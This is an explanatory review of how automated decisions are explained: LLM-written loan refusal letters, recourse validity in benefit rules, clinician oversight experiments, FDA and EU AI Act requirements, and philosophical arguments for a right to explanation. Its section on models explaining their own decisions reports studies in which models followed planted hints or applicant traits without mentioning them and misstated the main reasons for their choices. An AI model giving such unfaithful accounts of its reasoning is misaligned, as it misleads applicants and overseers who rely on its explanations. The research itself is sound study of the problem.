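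The researchers also varied what they told the language models about characteristics such as sex, age and race, which the scoring models had not used. They disclosed the characteristic, withheld it, or changed it and nothing else. When it was disclosed, the language models explained less to some groups or described them more negatively. These groups have faced discrimination or are associated by stereotype with worse outcomes. Withholding the characteristic mostly removed this difference, and using a more faithful language model removed the difference in accuracy, so a bank would need to do both.

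Careful instructions do not prevent errors about a factor's direction. The prompt in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* was already restrictive, and the paper concludes that the text has to be checked after the model has written it. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the draft, compares them with the SHAP table and returns any errors to the first model for correction. This makes the letter match the table, but if the bank chose a poor reference case, the letter will still repeat a misleading comparison.

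### Explaining a decision made by rules

Public agencies often decide applications by fixed rules, so the reason for a rejection is clear. Language models can still explain these decisions badly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Federal rules exclude families with net assets above $100,000 and, separately, families who own a home suitable for them to live in. This family is excluded under both rules.

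Gemma-4-12B, a small model from Google, received the rules and the application. It wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets below the limit and applies again, the authority will refuse the application again because the family owns a home.

#### Recourse validity

Arunkumar V calls the missing property recourse validity. An explanation has it if some change to the facts it cites, and to nothing else, would reverse the decision. The person's request must also stay the same, because a student who wants a grant gains nothing from learning that they qualify for a different kind of aid.

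Let x be the application, D the decision rule, and Δ the facts the explanation cites, excluding what the person is asking for. The explanation has recourse validity if there is an application y that differs from x only in the facts in Δ, and D(y) = allow.

For the fictional bank, "your income was too low" passes this test because the applicant would be approved with an income of 62 thousand. "You missed two payments" also passes, although the applicant cannot undo the missed payments. A stricter version of the test holds fixed the facts that an applicant cannot change, so the second explanation fails it.

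One true reason is enough here because the bank adds up points, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Under eligibility rules, a single disqualifying fact is usually enough for a refusal, whatever the rest of the application contains.

The study uses a known result from logic to predict when an explanation will fail. It defines a reason as a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal. An explanation has recourse validity exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from every reason. The housing family has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, and the explanation cites nothing from the second, so it lacks recourse validity. If all the reasons shared a changeable fact, citing that fact would be enough.

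#### The seven rule systems

Arunkumar V converted seven sets of rules into programs. Three cover US benefits: food assistance, public housing and student aid. The other four control access to computer systems, for example who may edit a shared document. Each program has few enough combinations of facts for a computer to try them all and calculate every reason for every refusal.

In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had several reasons, citing only one of them failed to give recourse 95% to 100% of the time, whichever reason was cited. The exception was a system in which the reasons shared a fact about the person's role.

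Twenty language models then explained refusals from a set of 420, half of which had several reasons and half only one. The larger models explained only the refusals with several reasons. With different prompts and repeated runs, this produced 141,750 explanations. Another language model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and the program determined whether changing those facts could reverse the decision. When a human listed the facts for a sample of 200 explanations, the program reached the same verdict 95% of the time.

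#### Why a true reason is not enough

People who evaluate explanations usually check whether the stated reasons are true. The study used AUROC, also called AUC in research comparing credit models, to measure how well this check identifies explanations that give recourse. AUROC is the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen explanation that gives recourse above a randomly chosen one that does not, counting ties as half.

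The check worked well when a refusal had only one reason, with an AUROC of 0.93 for the small models, but with several reasons it fell to 0.49 across all 20 models, which is no better than guessing. For example, if 60 of 100 letters to families like the one above mention only the assets and 40 mention both problems, all 100 pass because they are all true. Every comparison is then a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. In the study, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason would have left the person refused.

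Using a language model as the judge does not solve this if the model is asked the same question. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of explanations as correct or nearly so, and their ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from the others (AUROC 0.56 to 0.62). When the judges were asked whether the request would succeed if the person changed the facts cited, two scored 0.97 and 0.92, but the third scored only 0.67. An agency would therefore have to test its judge before relying on it.

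#### Small and frontier models

The table shows how often explanations gave recourse. Anyone can download the small models, which have 8 to 21 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The middle group is four downloadable models that worked through the problem at length before answering. The frontier group is five commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

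| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small models | Small models told to name every rule | 4 models with extended reasoning | 5 frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Across all refusals with several reasons, individual small models gave recourse in 23% to 70% of cases and frontier models in 92% to 99%. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to save money or keep applicants' data private, takes a much larger risk of sending explanations that give applicants no recourse. Even the frontier models failed in about one case in six when there were four or more reasons.

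Models also need access to the rules. Gemma-4-31B, one of the best downloadable models, gave recourse in 97% of cases when it had the rules and 58% when it had only the request and the decision. In public housing cases, its rate fell from 100% to 15%. A language model explaining the output of a credit model it cannot inspect similarly lacks information about how the decision was made.

#### What helped

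Telling the models to state exactly what the person should change made almost no difference, but telling them to name every rule behind the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 downloadable models that started below 90%. This instruction also made the explanations longer, and those from most of the small models included more irrelevant facts. Extended reasoning raised the rates of four models from 40–77% to 89–99%.

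The most reliable method was to calculate all the reasons from the rules and give the language model the list. Three small models given such a list gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. An organisation that runs its own rules can do this. The language model then only has to reword the list, and a program can check the finished letter against it.

Recourse validity is still a lenient standard, because an explanation meets it if some change to the facts it cites would work. The study also tested the specific changes that three small models recommended when told to say what the person should change. Only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

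The results also raise a problem for short refusal notices. Arunkumar V points out that a lender could give four reasons, the useful maximum suggested by the US commentary, and still leave out another that is enough for a refusal.

#### How far the results apply

The percentages do not show how often real applicants receive useless explanations. The study counted every combination of facts equally, and in its version of the housing rules only 12 of 2,304 combinations qualify. Real housing authorities presumably see a much larger share of eligible families and a smaller share with several disqualifications. The programs also simplify the rules, and the one for food assistance, for example, covers only people who live alone.

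Depending on the programme, 45% to 86% of the benefit refusals with several reasons were based on facts that the person could not change, such as immigration status, so no explanation could have given practical recourse. A good explanation would make this clear, but the study did not measure whether the models' explanations did.

This failure is less of a risk for lenders that use only a points formula, since one change can often make up the shortfall. But a lender may also have fixed exclusions, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy. A letter that tells an excluded applicant only about a low score would mislead them in the same way as the housing letter.

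### Models explaining their own decisions

If the fictional bank lets a language model decide on loans, there is no formula or rulebook from which to calculate the reasons. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can leave out something that influenced the decision, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

#### Planted hints

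Researchers can test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues.

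Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models changed their answers to match the hint in 10,276 cases. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

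A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Applicants would normally receive something based on the final answer, so a bank that wants to investigate a complaint should keep the reasoning as well.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and notes that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether the written steps contributed to the answer. It is less useful to a lender, because a refusal letter must not leave out a principal reason.

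#### Loan decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences on realistic decisions that the models making them did not mention. Seven models from 2025 acted as loan officers on up to 2,500 invented applications. The researchers changed one characteristic at a time and recorded whether the decision changed. They flagged a characteristic if it had a statistically significant effect on approvals but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

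Five of the seven models approved women slightly more often than men, by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English (by 4.8 points) and those who wrote formally (by 4.4). Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where religion had changed the decision.

In one pair of applications with identical finances, a single sentence about religion changed Claude's decision. When Claude refused the application, it described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but when it approved the application, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A refusal letter citing the debt ratio would have named a real weakness in the application but left out the sentence about religion that changed the result.

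These effects are small, and the researchers caution that their edits may sometimes have changed more than the intended characteristic. When they tested the same models on hiring and university admissions, they also found effects of sex or ethnicity that the models' explanations did not mention. Newer models may behave differently, but a lender would have to run such a test to find out.

#### Ranking the main reasons

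*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, 2026) tests whether language models can identify the main reasons for their own decisions, as a refusal notice would require. Eight models chose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients and named the three facts that had influenced them most, from 18 facts about the client such as age, assets and financial goals.

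The researchers measured each fact's influence in two ways. They changed the fact and counted how often the model chose a different adviser. They also hid all the other facts about the client and counted how often the choice stayed the same. On either measure, about 58% of responses left out a fact that scored higher than at least one of the three they named. The stated order matched the measured order only weakly, with average correlations of about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

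More reasoning improved the choice of facts. By the second measure, GPT-5.4 left out a higher-scoring fact in 76% of responses without reasoning and 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The first measure can underrate a model, because when two facts are each enough for a decision, changing either one alone doesn't change the decision. The second measure avoids that problem and gave almost the same overall result.

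Self-explanations contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked other models to predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. That could help a developer looking for faults, but a lender that owes someone accurate reasons needs a much higher standard.

#### When written reasoning is more reliable

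*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot solve the problem without it. On easier problems, a model may settle on an answer early and keep producing reasoning that no longer affects it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Current models could probably decide an ordinary loan application easily without writing anything down.

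When the model produces the explanation also matters. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input. If a bank asks the model why it refused an applicant only after the applicant complains, the new explanation may not match the original decision.

### Inspecting the model's internals

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers with access to these numbers can look in them for information that the written reasoning omits. One method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact such as the applicant's sex from the numbers. Young cites work that used probes to look for information, absent from the written reasoning, about whether an answer was correct.

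A successful probe shows that the model has the information, but not that the model used it. To find out whether it did, researchers have to alter the relevant numbers and see whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks as evidence that a model's internal representations of demographic characteristics can cause biases like those in their own findings.

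Such evidence could help a regulator who suspects that a lender's model uses sex or ethnicity. It would supplement a comparison of the model's decisions across groups, but it cannot yet replace the explanation a lender owes an applicant. In a refusal notice, the lender has to name the factors that mattered most, including any that nobody suspected, and these methods test only the characteristics that an investigator thought of.

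A bank that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see the model's internals, but it can still change the inputs and rerun the model, as in the loan and adviser experiments. If the bank needs reasons that it can prove, it would do better to use the language model only to extract facts that staff can check, such as the monthly rent stated in a lease, and use a readable formula to calculate the decision.

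## Explanations for clinicians and other human reviewers

Unlike an applicant, who reads an explanation after the decision, a loan officer or a doctor can read one beforehand and overrule the system. Rules on human oversight depend on the premise that reviewers who see why a system reached its output can catch its errors. Article 14 of the AI Act relies on this premise, and US medical device law uses it to determine which software is exempt from regulation. In most experiments, though, explanations have done more to make reviewers agree with a system than to help them notice its mistakes.

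### The FDA's test for clinical software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, some software that advises health professionals is not a device, so its maker can sell it without meeting the requirements for devices. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The software has to meet four conditions:

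1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with medical information, such as diagnoses, single laboratory results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

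Under the fourth condition, makers can use explanation to avoid regulation. They can still sell software that fails the condition, but as a device under the FDA's oversight.

Most of the disclosures the FDA recommends are about the evidence behind the software. The maker should describe the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the development data and the results of clinical studies, and should identify groups of patients for whom performance is untested or variable. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. The FDA also says clinicians benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient. For example, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease can pass if it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient matches their criteria and indicates what information was missing. These recommendations apply even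 if the software is complex or proprietary.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it would remain under FDA oversight. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the previous guidance, from 2022, placed this limit under the third condition, and the FDA still has not defined which decisions are time-critical.

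The FDA gives automation bias as a reason for the limit on urgent uses. But the fourth condition concerns what the software is meant to enable, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. A developer could therefore apparently qualify without showing that clinicians who read the explanation catch more errors.

In June 2024, Tazbaz (2024), an FDA director, announced non-binding principles from the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts for machine-learning products that do count as devices. The principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, include the model's logic as one item among many. The regulators consider it valuable to explain how a device reached its output "when this information is available and easily understood". They also recommend disclosing confidence intervals, known biases, and patient groups that are poorly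 represented in the data.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

An explanation can change reviewers' trust in a system, their agreement with it, or the accuracy of their final decisions without changing the other two. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured all three in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the image with similar parts of images from the model's training data.

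| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own estimates (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

Appropriate reliance means that the clinician followed the model's estimate when it was better than their own, or did not follow it when it was worse. Of the changes in the last column, only the small rise in confidence was statistically significant. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

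Individual results also varied widely around these averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after seeing explanations, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying it every time. They had no training in estimating age by eye, and in a task like that, more agreement with the model improves accuracy. When the model is worse than the reviewer, more agreement reduces accuracy.

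Trust is the least useful of the three outcomes for judging an explanation. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a review in which clear, relevant explanations raised trust and confusing ones sometimes lowered it. According to *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a good explanation may make up for some of the trust that an unreliable system loses. Hospital staff should distrust an unreliable system, so a hospital should not want this effect, even if a vendor might welcome it.

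### The 2023 trial of biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested the premise behind oversight rules more directly in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. They gave clinicians some predictions from a deliberately biased model to see whether explanations would expose the bias. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. As The Hospitalist reports, they read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

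Each clinician judged two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. About half also saw explanations, which, according to Michigan Engineering, highlighted the areas of the chest X-ray the model had used most. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
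|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from a 2.7-point loss to a 7.2-point gain. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that the highlighting protected clinicians, and it doesn't show that explanations made things worse either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss in its case against relying on explanations, but doesn't mention that the loss was larger without explanations.

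Jabbour explains in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlighted patch of lung may look medically sensible even if the model misread it. Under the FDA's first condition, a model that reads X-rays is a device however good its explanations are, so the trial casts doubt on the reasoning behind the fourth condition more than on its application to any particular product.

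### Later experiments

Newer explanations are often sentences instead of highlighted images, but they have had similar effects. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of decisions that followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

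These figures show how average accuracy can improve without anyone getting better at finding errors. Suppose a system advises on 100 loan applications and gives the right advice on 80. At the rates in the experiment, loan officers would reach the right decision in about 64 cases without explanations and 67 with them. Either way, they would correct only about eight of the system's 20 errors. The gain comes from officers agreeing more often with a system that is usually right, and the bank could get it more cheaply by telling them how accurate the system is.

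*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by language models increased reliance on AI predictions without meaningfully improving accuracy. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. The more persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction and then its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were correct both before and after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. The experiment found no evidence that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, which is when a human overseer most needs help.

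Some results are more encouraging. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* cites a 2024 radiography study in which doctors were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual image than with ones that compared it to typical examples. The form of an explanation can therefore matter, although Nicolson and colleagues found no clear benefit from a method that also pointed to parts of the image.

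Studies differ on whether explanations help less experienced people. The same paper on arousal diagnostics reports research in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Both results would follow if novices rely more on what they are told, since explanations would then help them when the system is right and mislead them when it is wrong. An organisation that gives explanations to junior staff therefore needs to know how often its system errs.

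#### What 51 imaging studies measured

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. For each outcome, the table counts only the studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
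| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third row partly reflects the benefit of having AI at all, so it is weaker evidence for explanations than it appears. In one of the 23 positive studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and explanations. Nearly all of the improvement came from the predictions, and the further gain from explanations was not statistically significant.

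The last row bears most directly on oversight and has the fewest studies. In one of the two studies with negative results, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong. The two studies with positive results used explanations designed to prevent easy acceptance. One added friction to the process and the other presented contrasting explanations.

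Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had only ten clinicians. Only one study tested explanations in live use. Its 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing an accurate model's predictions and heat maps.

Many of the reviewers in this research were clinicians, but loan officers, recruiters and benefits staff work with different evidence and under different pressures. An organisation that employs them should run its own test that includes some outputs it knows to be wrong, and count how many of those its staff correct.

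### Should validation replace explanation?

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false reassurance about individual patients. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. A doctor who sees the right part of the lung highlighted may assume that the model responded to the shadow they noticed, when it could have responded to something irrelevant in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend "rigorous internal and external validation", as Nicolson and colleagues quote them. Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, while external validation uses data from elsewhere, such as other hospitals.

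*From Algorithm to Bedside* gives clinicians seven questions to ask about an AI tool, and they fit this view. The questions include whether researchers studied similar patients, what the tool was compared with and what happens when it is wrong. None is about the reasons behind a single prediction.

Defenders of explanations reply that a model can pass validation for the wrong reasons. For example, LIME revealed that Ribeiro and colleagues' message classifier relied on words in the headers. An internal test would have missed this shortcut because the test messages had the same headers. An external test might have caught it, but only if someone had chosen data without the shortcut. The FDA similarly says in its transparency principles that knowing how a device works can help people identify bias.

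This is a good argument for giving explanations to developers and validators, who can examine many cases and then test their suspicions, but a weaker one for showing them to a doctor with one patient and a few minutes. Even for developers, explanations do not reliably reveal shortcuts. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal spurious correlations, and other work showing that many heat maps do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain.

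The second reply concerns consent. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes work arguing that explanations can strengthen patients' autonomy by giving them and their clinicians more information. A patient can challenge a recommendation more easily if they know what it was based on, as with the vegan patient in Huang and Grote's example. But a patient deciding whether to accept treatment also needs to know how often the system is wrong for people like them, and only validation can show that.

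The two sides therefore disagree more about whether explanations can substitute for evidence of performance than about whether they have any use. The experiments favour Ghassemi and colleagues on the question of substitution. However, validation only estimates how often a system fails. It cannot show that the system has failed for a particular patient, so somebody still has to look for signs of error in individual cases.

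### What practitioners say about Articles 13 and 14

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be interpretable by deployers (Article 13) and open to effective human oversight (Article 14), but it doesn't specify how. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight European experts in law, compliance and AI about putting these articles into practice. Only eight of the 50 people contacted were interviewed, so they may not be representative.

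Several of the experts complained that the act does not define what counts as transparent or interpretable. They feared companies would respond with superficial explanations that satisfy auditors without helping anyone. One thought common tools such as SHAP were too technical for most users, and others said few companies had staff who could apply them properly. The experts wanted clearer standards, rules tailored to each sector, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test ways of complying under supervision.

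Two of the eight also said that making a model interpretable makes it much less accurate. That is too pessimistic for loan records, though more plausible for images and text.

Hummel and colleagues worked through the act's requirements for a real system under development. The system helps coordinators of an intensive care unit decide which patients they can move to another ward when beds run out. A neural network predicts how much longer each patient will need intensive care and the risks of death and readmission, but it does not recommend whom to move. The most dangerous error would be to predict a short stay for someone who is still very ill.

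The team expected to keep retraining the network and perhaps change its design, so it considered only methods that work with any model. Its example display uses SHAP to show the five most important measurements over several hours, with colours indicating whether each one lengthened or shortened the predicted stay. Clinicians had asked for a way to question a prediction. An experiment like those above could test whether the display lets them catch a predicted stay that is too short.

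Hummel and colleagues point out that the act assigns duties to providers and deployers but barely covers the needs of clinicians who use the system. They also conclude that explanation methods alone cannot meet the act's requirements. A hospital could give its coordinators an excellent display and still fail to provide effective oversight if they lacked the time or authority to depart from the prediction.

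### What helps a reviewer most

An explanation helps most when it leads the reviewer to a fact they can check. Suppose the fictional bank's loan officer sees that missed payments lowered the score. The officer may accept this as a good reason for refusal even if the payments belong to someone else with the same name. If the explanation also gives the lender and the dates, the officer can compare them with the applicant's own records and find the mistake. Similarly, a doctor using the kidney program in the FDA's example can look up the guideline. A heat map or a list of SHAP values usually gives the reviewer no such fact to check.

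A confidence estimate can help an organisation decide which cases need more attention, but only if confident outputs are more often right. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of the 22 people interviewed worried about AI that is confidently wrong, and a surgeon feared that junior doctors would not feel able to question it.

Even an excellent signal of doubt can have side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. One group saw all of a model's predictions. For the other group, the software withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below cover the wrong predictions and a few correct ones that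 the software also withheld to make the test more realistic.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was unnecessary | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Untreated when treatment was necessary | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction for a disease to mean that the patient did not have it. The problem appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice, so training might reduce it. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, an advantage that no real product has.

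A confidence estimate would not help the victim of the namesake error. Their score is far below the pass mark, so a system that measured confidence by distance from the pass mark would report high confidence in the refusal.

**A second opinion** is the best protection against errors that look reasonable, provided that the second reviewer forms a view before seeing the system's output. In the same experiment, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its wrong predictions. If only one of two reviewers saw a wrong prediction and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 19% of cases (0.50 × 0.38). The true figure is probably higher, since difficult cases tend to mislead everyone. When the reviewers disagree, someone also has to work out who is right.

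A second reviewer costs much more than a line of text, so most organisations would have to reserve second reviews for decisions that are serious, hard to reverse or disputed. In the loan example, a second officer who worked from the applicant's payment records without seeing the score would find no missed payments and approve the loan.

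## Values that favour different explanations

Reviewers want explanations to help them make better decisions. A refused applicant wants one for other reasons, and philosophers disagree about which of those reasons obliges the bank to give one. Which reason it is affects what the bank has to provide, because an explanation that helps applicants plan may not help them find out whether the bank treated them fairly.

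### Why owe an explanation at all?

| Reason for owing an explanation | What the applicant mainly needs | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| People should be able to plan their lives | Recourse | With the same debt, an income of 40.2 thousand would bring approval |
| People should get fair treatment | Comparisons between people | Approval rates in different groups for applicants with similar finances |
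| Outsiders should be able to hold the bank to account | Records that they can check | The formula, the data and a log of what the loan officer did |
| People deserve respect | Reasons they could accept | Why high debt together with a missed payment justifies a refusal |

**Planning.** Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) starts from a general account of rights, in which a right limits what decision-makers may do. A right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose no greater burden than everyone could reasonably accept. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, work within their rules and hold them to account. Vredenburgh thinks this matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot realistically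 avoid.

To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally enables someone to satisfy them. In lending, Vredenburgh means what causes people to repay, which differs from what changes a model's output. Her view therefore favours improvement-focused recourse, which would make the applicant a better borrower, over the nearest counterfactual. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, adds that even a reliable and fair algorithm can undermine people's autonomy if it hides important ways they could affect the result.

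**Fair treatment.** In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs that used personality tests. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position could not have used this evidence, because they would not know why the employers considered the test relevant.

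Even a full account of Behm's own result would not have shown how the test affected other people with his diagnosis. US regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer hires people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another, the second group's rate is 60% of the first's, which no single applicant could discover from their own rejection.

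**Accountability.** To identify overpaid welfare recipients, an Australian government algorithm spread their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while they were entitled to benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct false debts without an explanation of their own case. They could do so because they knew what they had earned and when. If the fault had been in data that only the government held, they would have needed access to that data as well.

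**Respect.** Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, connect respect for people with what they could reasonably endorse. A counterfactual can tell an applicant how to satisfy a rule without giving them any reason to accept it. Vredenburgh calls the missing part a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it.

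An organisation can combine several kinds of explanation. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists six: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact.

### Would accuracy be enough?

Some philosophers think an accurate system needs no explanation. Buijsman (2026) reports several versions of this view in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. London points out that medicine has often lacked a theoretical understanding of why treatments work, so preferring explainable but less accurate AI could leave patients undiagnosed. Krishnan adds that statistics on outcomes can reveal discrimination without any explanation of the model.

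Buijsman replies that outcomes also depend on the people who use the system. In one experiment he cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with help from an 86% accurate AI, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, because they put in less effort.

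These results show that an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, but they don't show that explanations would help. Buijsman acknowledges that attributions and counterfactuals have made little difference in experiments. He also accepts that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, this argument gives no reason to reject it. His remaining argument is that people should be able to influence and challenge decisions about them even when the outcomes would be the same.

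In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that most versions of the right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other ways of achieving the same goods. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

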